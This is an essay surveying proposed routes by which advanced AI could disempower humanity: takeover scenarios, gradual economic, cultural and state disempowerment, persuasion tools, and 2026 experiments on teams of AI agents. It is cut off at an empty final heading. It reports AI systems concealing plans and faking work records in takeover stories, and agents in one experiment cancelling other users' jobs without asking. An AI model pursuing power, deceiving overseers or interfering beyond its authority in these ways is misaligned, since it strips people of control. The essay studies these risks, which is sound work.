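# Simple Routes by Which Advanced AI Could Disempower Humanity

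## What disempowerment means and which simple routes are proposed most often

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that humanity loses effective influence over its own future. People could survive that loss and even stay prosperous. The idea comes from a wider debate over whether advanced AI, roughly AI that matches or outdoes people at most intellectual work, might permanently damage human civilisation. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have contributed to the debate, as often in blog posts and forum threads as in journals.

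Two accounts of how AI could disempower humanity dominate the debate. In the older one, takeover, AI systems pursue their own aims and gain control against human wishes. Researchers call a system misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. In the newer hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them as workers, in government and as companions, even if no AI system seeks power. Many people find neither account convincing and expect societies to resist and adapt, as they have with earlier technologies.

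A simple route is a path to disempowerment that uses existing kinds of technology and ordinary social processes, with no elaborate secret plan. In much of the serious literature, people lose power because they come to depend on AI for income, take its advice, and let it run the systems they rely on. A channel is an area, such as the economy or persuasion, through which influence passes from people to AI systems.

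### Three ways of losing power

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes two senses of "power" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. He derives three forms of disempowerment from these two senses.

Domination is illegitimate power over another. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the team does not dominate the players, because they consent and benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which requires food, shelter, social ties and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, regardless of how they used to exert it. A world under a single human dictator would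 not count as disenfranchised, since a human would still be shaping civilisation.

Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement all have small-scale examples in everyday life. A warehouse worker whose manager can cancel shifts at will, with no appeal, is dominated, and some philosophers hold that this is true even in weeks when the manager is kind. A family that cannot find a flat within reach of work because richer bidders have taken them all is partly incapacitated, though nobody gives it orders. Disenfranchisement resembles life in a company town where residents have good pay and good houses but no vote on what the company does with the town.

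The forms can occur separately. Bales imagines an AI system that grows rich and hires people. It would direct their labour, but their lives might be no worse. He also imagines humanity keeping the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would live well on Earth but have no say in the broadest course of events. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves somewhat open whether it should be called disempowerment, because that depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be.

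Bales argues that AI systems could become powerful without disempowering people. They could gain the power to do things without dominating anyone, just as a researcher who cures cancer becomes wealthy while making patients healthier. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gather power concern this power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. To disempower people, the systems would also have to take resources that people need, use their gains to rule them, or reshape the world in ways that leave less room for them. Bales thinks the most radical outcomes depend on very strong assumptions, above all that AI systems will have goals that cover long periods and large scales. A system whose only goal is to give one good stock tip in the next minute has little reason to seize anything. He calls the existing arguments for the strong assumptions speculative.

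Bales discusses only takeover, but his three forms fit gradual disempowerment about as well, though one case is hard to classify. AI systems might shape what people want until people freely choose whatever suits the AI. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. If the test is effective influence, it surely counts, because voters who want only what their advisers have taught them to want can still vote but have lost much of the influence that voting was meant to give them.

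People can lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that most writing on "loss of control" is about whether operators can constrain the AI system itself, and overlooks control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. AI could disrupt that supply without any AI system gaining control of it. The paper also describes control as having levels, so a group may lose control over minor matters but keep it over important ones.

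### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Writers sometimes conflate disempowerment and extinction. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment. This is logically sound, since dead people have no influence, but it can cause confusion because a reason to think people could lose their influence falls far short of a reason to think they would all die.

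*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means no human remains alive. Irreversible collapse means humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, although some people may survive. Recovery would not require restoring today's institutions or technology, only enough for a viable future. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, although people may still be materially prosperous.

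One endpoint can lead to another. Bales points out that many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity continues to exist, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. But each endpoint needs its own evidence. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why populations scattered across the planet, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to adapt. Predicting permanent disempowerment instead requires explaining a quieter process in which authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear.

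Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the start of this process does not prove that it will end in permanent disempowerment. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before. People can delegate without losing their influence, as long as they can still overrule or replace the system and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A company that hands its purchasing to software this year can return it to staff next year. Permanent disempowerment would mean that at some point nobody can reverse the delegation, and this permanence is the hardest part to prove.

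Prosperity is a poor guide to whether people are being disempowered. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, the economy grows strongly and people keep considerable wealth, and may well get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. The labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, falls towards zero. People live on investments, government transfers or a universal basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. Near the end, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as vast computing projects with goals that mean nothing to any human.

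In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by conventional measures. AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Resource-hungry goods that only people want become expensive, and then markets stop producing them. Some things, such as entertainment, might stay cheap throughout. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and housing on a system they neither understand nor influence.

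They make the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment for culture, and illustrate the relative case with a real example. Many Indigenous peoples of North America now make more elaborate traditional art than before, spread their knowledge through digital media and maintain stronger ties between tribes, but their cultures still have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole might similarly thrive but have little influence beside a machine-made one. In the absolute case, culture would change too fast for people to follow, or would actively work against them.

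Relative disempowerment is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Relative disempowerment would also be much harder for people to notice, because their incomes could rise every year even though they no longer controlled the world, and there might be no particular moment that prompted them to object. Under absolute disempowerment, people who could not afford food would know that something had gone wrong.

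### What makes a route simple

By June 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had asked the public for stories of how an AI might take over. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, and began with a classic story from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. In the story, an AI learns enough about protein folding to design new proteins for particular jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, some of which promise delivery within 72 hours. It then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds better machines, which build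 still better ones, until the AI has nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule.

MIRI gave two reasons for wanting other stories: knowing the possible routes would help with preparation, and concrete, plausible pictures of doom would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments do. It asked for ways an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain substantial physical resources using technology that "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years", which meant little nanotechnology or quantum computing.

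The protein story is hard to believe because it depends on three things that a simple route has to do without. It needs engineering that nobody has. It needs concealment, because the plan fails if anyone works out what the vials are for. And it contains a step that would look odd to anyone watching, in which a stranger mixes unexplained chemicals on instructions from the internet. A simple route consists of ordinary steps taken openly, such as somebody buying a better accounting program or a ministry adopting an automated adviser because the neighbouring ministry did.

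Whether a route counts as simple in this sense can change as technology advances. In late 2020 the program AlphaFold 2 became famous for solving the protein-folding problem. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a much later essay, describes how it reduced laborious laboratory analysis to a few seconds' wait. After AlphaFold 2, the first step of Yudkowsky's story no longer sounded like fantasy, although predicting the shape of a known protein is still some way from designing one that builds machines.

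The replies to MIRI's request contain most of the simple routes that later authors worked out at length. One reader proposed that an AI system could acquire resources legitimately by running a very successful business, and named Google, Walmart and Tesco as companies that had grown huge through clever use of computing. Others objected, citing competition law, the limits on what a chief executive can order staff to do, and the size of the US government, which by one commenter's figures spent more in a year than the ten largest companies were worth. Another reader proposed a chain of break-ins in which the system uses a known software flaw to enter some computers, finds passwords and signing keys there, and sends out a malicious update that gives it access to the rest. The best answer cited Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, though wrecking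 machines is very different from making useful things with them.

In the simplest proposal, an AI system gives free advice to anyone who asks. The advice is so good that the people and organisations who follow it outdo those who refuse, and before long most of the world does what the system recommends. Nobody breaks a law or lies, and the only invention required is the AI system itself.

One sceptic thought the exercise amounted to a request for scary stories, and a second agreed and offered a parody set in 1920. In the parody, an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human calculator can compete, so the AI does the sums for every big company and takes over the world. In reality, arithmetic became nearly free, but nobody used it to rule the world because everyone had access to it. This counts against any story in which a single AI system wins through an ability that only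 it has. It has less force when everyone has the ability and uses it, as in the advice route and most accounts of gradual disempowerment.

### The channels and who proposes them

Several of the best-known accounts do not require an AI system with aims of its own. Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes companies, police forces and legislatures that use AI to pursue what they can measure and drift away from what people want. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes automated companies that trade mostly with one another and come to run facilities that people cannot do without. Kulveit and colleagues trace the loss of human influence through the economy, culture and the state together.

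In *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asks what happens if AI gets better at changing minds before it gets good at everything else. He lists six kinds of tool. Analysers test and target messages, as political campaigns already do. Feeders choose what news a person sees. Chatbots talk to people directly, and their owners could retrain them to spread a belief instead of holding attention. Coaches read the history of a conversation and tell their users what to say next. Drugs might make a listener more suggestible. The last kind works only on other AI systems. An attacker steals a copy of the target and experiments on it until some input makes it agree.

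Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools to improve because AI systems can learn from millions of conversations. Many persuasive strategies work only after long refinement on a particular sort of person, which no human has the time or records to do. He imagines a system that has learned to raise a topic, let the target reject it, change the subject sympathetically and return a week later, because this sequence raises the rate of agreement from 10% to 50%. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) He thinks much weaker tools would still be a big deal, such as ones that make a message spread 10% more readily or a request succeed 30% more often.

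Better advertising could lead to disempowerment by strengthening ideologies. Movements would use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Larger movements would have more money and data to build better tools. Kokotajlo therefore expects fewer, more powerful ideologies that are harder to leave, and a public that is worse at noticing and solving problems, including AI. He thinks it is possible but improbable that argument-making software on every side would instead help the truth to win, given how the previous two decades of internet use had gone.

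He expects slow progress, improving defences and a real but not massive deterioration in public reasoning, and he gives only a 5% chance that persuasion tools will matter more than the standard problem of misaligned AI. His post bears on disempowerment because he argues that the date that matters is the point after which it is too late to reduce the risk, which may come well before any AI system takes over anything.

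Other accounts start from AI systems with aims of their own. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of what a vastly superhuman system might do. It could improve its own design, hack software across the world, manipulate people, generate great wealth, plan better than any human and develop weapons that overpower armies. Karnofsky then argues that AI systems of roughly human ability would be dangerous enough in large numbers, because they could use money, human allies, hacking and military equipment. In Part II of Christiano's post, systems that seek influence make themselves useful until society could not recover if they all failed at once. The MIRI essay holds that people will willingly hand over the economy and critical infrastructure, well before any system uses these for its own purposes.

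Some of these accounts are simpler than others. Bostrom's list includes new weapons. Karnofsky's AI systems follow a concealed plan, biding their time and faking their work records, though most of their tools are familiar. In Christiano's Part II and the MIRI essay, the AI systems reach their position by ordinary steps, because they are useful and people willingly adopt them, and only the takeover that follows is out of the ordinary.

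The table below is a hand count of nine prominent accounts, not a survey of the literature, and another reader might fill some cells differently. A channel counts if it contributes to the outcome the account describes, but not if it is only mentioned in passing. Manipulation used only to recruit particular accomplices counts under human helpers rather than persuasion. Christiano's two parts have separate rows because only Part II depends on AI systems having aims of their own.

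| Account | Needs an AI with aims of its own? | Economy | Persuasion and advice | Infrastructure and computer systems | State and military functions | Culture and companionship | Recruited human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to MIRI's request (by 2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Bostrom's list, as Karnofsky retells it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Christiano, Part I (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
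| Christiano, Part II (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kokotajlo (2020) | No | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Critch (2021) | No: companies' systems maximise production, but none has to seek power | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| MIRI, *Takeover Not Required* | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
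| **Total of nine** | **5** | **8** | **6** | **6** | **5** | **2** | **2** |

The economy appears most often by a clear margin, in every account except Kokotajlo's post. Persuasion and infrastructure each appear in six accounts, state and military functions in five, and culture and human helpers in two each.

The economy stays first under every reasonable change to the counting rules, but some changes break the tie for second place. Counting Karnofsky's manipulation of would-be allies as persuasion would put persuasion ahead. The table leaves out Sienicki and Sienicki because they sort pathways mainly by what starts the failure, such as misalignment, misuse or careless competition. But dependence on critical infrastructure and instability in computer networks come first on their list of broad pathways, so adding them would favour infrastructure. Without Bostrom's list and Karnofsky's own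 account, the least simple of the nine, the economy appears in six of the remaining seven, persuasion in five and infrastructure in four.

The channels also differ depending on whether the AI has aims of its own. All five accounts in which it does involve infrastructure and computer systems, compared with one of the four in which it doesn't. Recruited helpers appear only in accounts where the AI has aims, and culture only in those where nobody does. Persuasion and the economy appear in both kinds of account, so they are the best channels for comparing the two.

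A high count shows that a route has received attention, not that it is probable. The nine accounts come from a fairly small circle of people who read one another's work. Karnofsky refers his readers to Christiano's post. Kokotajlo opens with a line about AI-powered "memetic warfare" (a contest of ideas that spread from mind to mind), and the same line appears in a reader's comment under Christiano's post. The eight accounts that name the economy are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be.

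These sources also describe two different mechanisms. In Bostrom's list and Karnofsky's account, AI systems acquire money to buy what they need for a plan. In the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, no plan is necessary. Businesses automate because their competitors do, and eventually no one has to pay people to work.

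## The view that people lose influence because they are no longer needed

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts with why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people believe and repeat them. An institution that let too many people starve or give up would have damaged itself, so it had a reason to look after them even when nobody in charge cared. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

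If AI can do most of what institutions need people for, and do it more cheaply, people lose the protection of being needed. Their deliberate influence also weakens, because much of its force came from being needed. A strike costs an employer almost nothing if it can replace the workers overnight, and a boycott by people without wages costs businesses little. Institutions also reward some conduct that harms people, such as selling addictive products, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state then reinforce one another until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

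The argument does not require today's institutions to be just. States that depended entirely on people have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But they needed people to carry out their orders, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove even these limits.

### The economy, culture and the state

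A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living. The buyer has money to spend because somebody wants their work too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that pay for work has taken about 60% of national income for over a century. So the economy mostly produces what people want, and relies mostly on their work to do it.

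Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the judgement around them. A calculator did the sum, but someone still had to know which sum to do. AI could do both, and workers who lost their jobs might then have no more sophisticated work to move into. Competition pushes each firm to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. And once students and employers expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so people are replaced sooner. In the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise early in the process and collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers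 were safe from replacement.

The argument about culture comes partly from evolutionary theory. Beliefs, habits and art compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them, while others spread more like parasites, harming the people who hold them. Until now, even harmful ideas needed living people to hold them, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a creed could become. If AI systems write, pass on and consume much of culture, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it ruins.

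Each step towards that point looks harmless on its own. An AI companion, for example, offers unlimited patience, which few people find in their friends. Once much of conversation and news passes through AI, people who avoid it will be at a disadvantage, much as people who go to court without a lawyer are now. Societies slowly learned to resist spam and online radicalisation, and faster change would give them less time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation.

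Kulveit and colleagues give one small real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the data companies used to train later models. Unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The persona survived partly because models reproduce it so easily. The example is only partial, though, because the persona would not have spread if people had not found it fascinating.

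Governments have needed their citizens for money, administration and force. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance drove states to develop more inclusive and responsive institutions. Even a dictator needs guards and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could reduce this reliance in each area. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, which might leave governments as independent of their citizens as some oil states are. People could not appeal to the conscience of automated police and armies, and better surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it formed. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to understand without help. Elections might continue as before while politicians asked AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was.

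Automated force is probably the most serious item on this list. When voting and money fail, people turn to mass refusal and finally to revolt, and both work only if some soldiers and police stand aside.

### How a loss in one area speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because influence between them can run in either direction. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both the law and attitudes to smoking. If an economy stopped serving people, its wealth could buy political and cultural influence in the same way, and AI systems might be better than any human lobbyist at finding opportunities to do so.

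Fixing one loss of influence can also cause another. Suppose automation eliminates wages, and the state responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. They have lost leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding something the government needs, and the government has gained leverage over them because it controls their income. Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Asking the state to protect culture from manipulative AI gives officials more control over what people read and hear. Giving voters more direct power makes the state more vulnerable to AI's effects on culture.

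The same incentives act in all three areas at once. AI companies oppose rules that would cut their future profits, states race one another for military and economic advantage, and some people who want close relationships with AI try to reduce the stigma against such relationships. As a result, there may be no institution still working well enough to correct the others.

The income example is the most persuasive part of the argument, because the obvious remedy for poverty makes the loss of influence worse. But it assumes that governments answer to citizens mainly because governments need them. Constitutions, habit and officials' consciences may matter more, and people who expect society to adapt dispute this assumption.

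### Earlier versions of the argument

Organisations already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure, and in Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these and other goals because it can search through vastly more strategies. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote requires understanding what would be good for him, which is hard to measure. A police force might at first use AI to reduce complaints by policing better, but hiding failures and suppressing complaints would later reduce them further. Investors might own ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change something in the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

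For a while people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually this work would become too complicated for unaided people, who would hand it to AI systems with measurable goals of their own. States that slowed this shift would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because how prosperous a society looks is one of the easiest things to measure.

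Christiano presents his scenario as the result of researchers failing at intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its user wants. The systems in Part I of his account pursue a substitute for what people want. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems may do exactly what their users ask, and people still lose influence because they are no longer needed. The two mechanisms can easily combine, because an institution that Kulveit and colleagues would describe as rewarding harmful conduct is often measuring the wrong thing.

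*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells Critch's 2021 story of automated companies. Management software improves until managers have almost automated their own jobs. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight, along with factories whose robots can build nearly anything, begin to supply one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Life gets better in almost every country for a time, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. The companies' software has learned from copying human executives to pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status. Once the companies no longer have to please people, they deplete farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, but by then people rely on them for basic needs. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down, and decades of hardship follow.

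Critch and Russell compare this with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate or shut down. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. Their only real example of many automated systems doing damage together, the "flash crash" of 2010, was much milder. Trading programs from different firms interacted in a way that wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and people then stepped in and reversed the damage.

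The 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tries to explain how the production web can operate with nobody steering it. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker stops to look in a window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch tells the production web story with managers automated first, then with engineers automated first, then with banks that keep pace instead of falling behind, and every version ends in extinction. He concludes that correcting or closing one company would not be enough, and that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself. Because he wrote all three versions, their common ending illustrates what he means by robustness but is not evidence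 that real economies have it.

Critch's scenario requires a bigger change in the economy than Kulveit and colleagues' does, but it depends less on changes elsewhere. Companies have to become physically self-sufficient, which goes well beyond needing fewer workers, and Critch says little about culture.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the sudden catastrophe of most takeover stories with an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. In an example set in 2040, fabricated video and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any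 news source cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without destroying humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that spread worldwide. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the pandemic is an awkward example because economies recovered from it. The accumulative account also depends on AI going visibly wrong, through misuse, malfunction and bad policy, whereas in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, society could keep running and the AI systems could work very well.

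### Would AI systems that do as they are told prevent this?

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI risk, raised the main objection early, in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He complained that Christiano's wording misled people, since a Vox article had taken Part I to mean that humans would become irrelevant, with no hint of armed conflict. Shulman thought the end state had to include AI systems controlling armed force, so that people could not take power back even if they united. Christiano replied that people would lose well before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. But he accepted that he had understated how bad the outcome would be. Even in Part I, he expected a forcible takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year.

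Shulman then questioned whether a partial loss of control could last. He argued that people with fairly reliable AI would immediately use it to build more reliable AI, and would together undo most of the damage from things like news feeds tuned to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo damage, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine a lasting middle state only if control differed between countries. AI systems might take over the United States and China, for instance, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control.

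The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He focused on Part I because he saw it as the last period in which anyone could have acted, though he admitted that this period might be short.

Shulman's point is strong against Part I, which assumes AI systems that do not really do what people want. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who reply that society as a whole can drift away from human interests while every AI system correctly follows its user's goals. For example, a company might have an honest AI chief executive that consults the board before each large decision. Rivals whose boards ask fewer questions move faster and win the contracts. The AI system reports this, and the board tells it to consult less. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow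 down, but none can arrange this alone, so people end up with less control even though every AI system has obeyed them.

One good objection to this view is that an AI system isn't really serving its owners if it leaves them with less and less of what they want. A good system would warn a company's board where things were heading and help it negotiate with other boards, or with a government that could bind them all. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with the competition.

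The other answer is that looking after people is cheap. Suppose that companies run purely for growth reinvest 99% of their returns, while companies that also provide for people reinvest 95%, and that each group grows in proportion to what it reinvests. By the time the growth-only companies have grown 10,000-fold, the others have grown about 6,900-fold. If each group began with half the economy, the companies that provide for people would still have about 41%, so competition would take a very long time to drive them out. But this calculation leaves out speed. A company that waits for human approval may lose a contract, which could cost it far more than 4% of its returns. The argument also applies only to people who own shares or have a claim on someone who does. Everyone else would depend on the state, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

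Obedient AI would therefore remove the crudest versions of the danger. Whether it would remove the rest depends partly on how well many AI systems behave together when each is doing its own job, which is an empirical question.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In two software tasks, the team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers.

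One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest needed to reach 95%, would alone push the average above $1,000. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and looked at which goal the agents sacrificed.

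Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on the other software task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So we can learn little about a team from testing one of its agents alone, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

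Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Programmers kept to their own part of the code. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced that advantage to 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model read the transcripts and labelled the behaviour.

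Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work and to make one programmer a safety lead with authority to change any file. A similar approach worked for teams of eleven or twelve agents writing consulting proposals, some for unethical purposes such as evading sanctions. With an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored higher on ethics than the single agent.

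These teams had one employer and one shared task, but in society AI agents will mostly work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested that case in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, several users competed for something scarce, such as an overnight computing budget for researchers, machines for checking code before a release deadline, or places in a fully booked clinic. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) out of an allowance of 100 million.

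The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code-checking machines | Value of finished work, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
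| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a joint food order or booked a trip after one user had made a particular request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs four to seven times per run without asking, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs with such interference. In the food and travel tasks, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time when it committed to the order.

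Many of these failures were easy to fix. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 runs without changes, 46% succeeded, compared with 73% when they blocked the checkout until an agent had read its messages. Firmer booking instructions raised the clinic score for separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's score.

Agents can also hinder each other by thinking alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT models choose between roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the alternative almost empty, which raised the average journey time from 64 minutes to 95.

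All three experiments undermine the assumption that well-behaved agents will behave well as a group. They give weaker support to the idea that AI can serve each user well while the overall outcome is bad, because in many cases the agents served their own users badly too. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. An agent that never acts on its researcher's behalf, or sends an urgent patient to a waiting list, is doing a poor job, and better agents might not make these mistakes. The sepsis teams are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each programmer finished its assigned part and the harm appeared only in the combined work.

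Real societies differ from these simulations in ways that could make the problem better or worse. No simulated agent could go bankrupt or lose a war, so the experiments lacked the competitive pressure central to the argument, which is the main reason to expect people to leave a known problem alone. None of the experiments measured a loss of human influence. The researchers kept full control, saw the score after every run and rewrote the instructions when they disliked it. In an economy, nobody has that authority over all the agents, and people disagree about how to score the results. Paliskara and colleagues similarly warn that shared workspaces may have no team lead.

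The arrangements that worked best are also hard to scale up. Several of them put one agent in charge of the whole or had one agent serve everybody. For a country, that would mean either a government strong enough to direct everyone's AI, which shifts the burden onto the state, or a single AI system that the whole population relied on.

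## The view that AI systems with aims of their own could take power by ordinary means

If a whole population relied on one AI system, it would matter greatly whether that system had aims its users never intended. A simple version of the worry is that AI systems with such aims could take power using money, human helpers and jobs that people gladly gave them, even if they were no cleverer than people. The best-known stories about this danger are easy to dismiss because they involve a system with an enormous intellect that invents new kinds of weapons.

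### Strength in numbers

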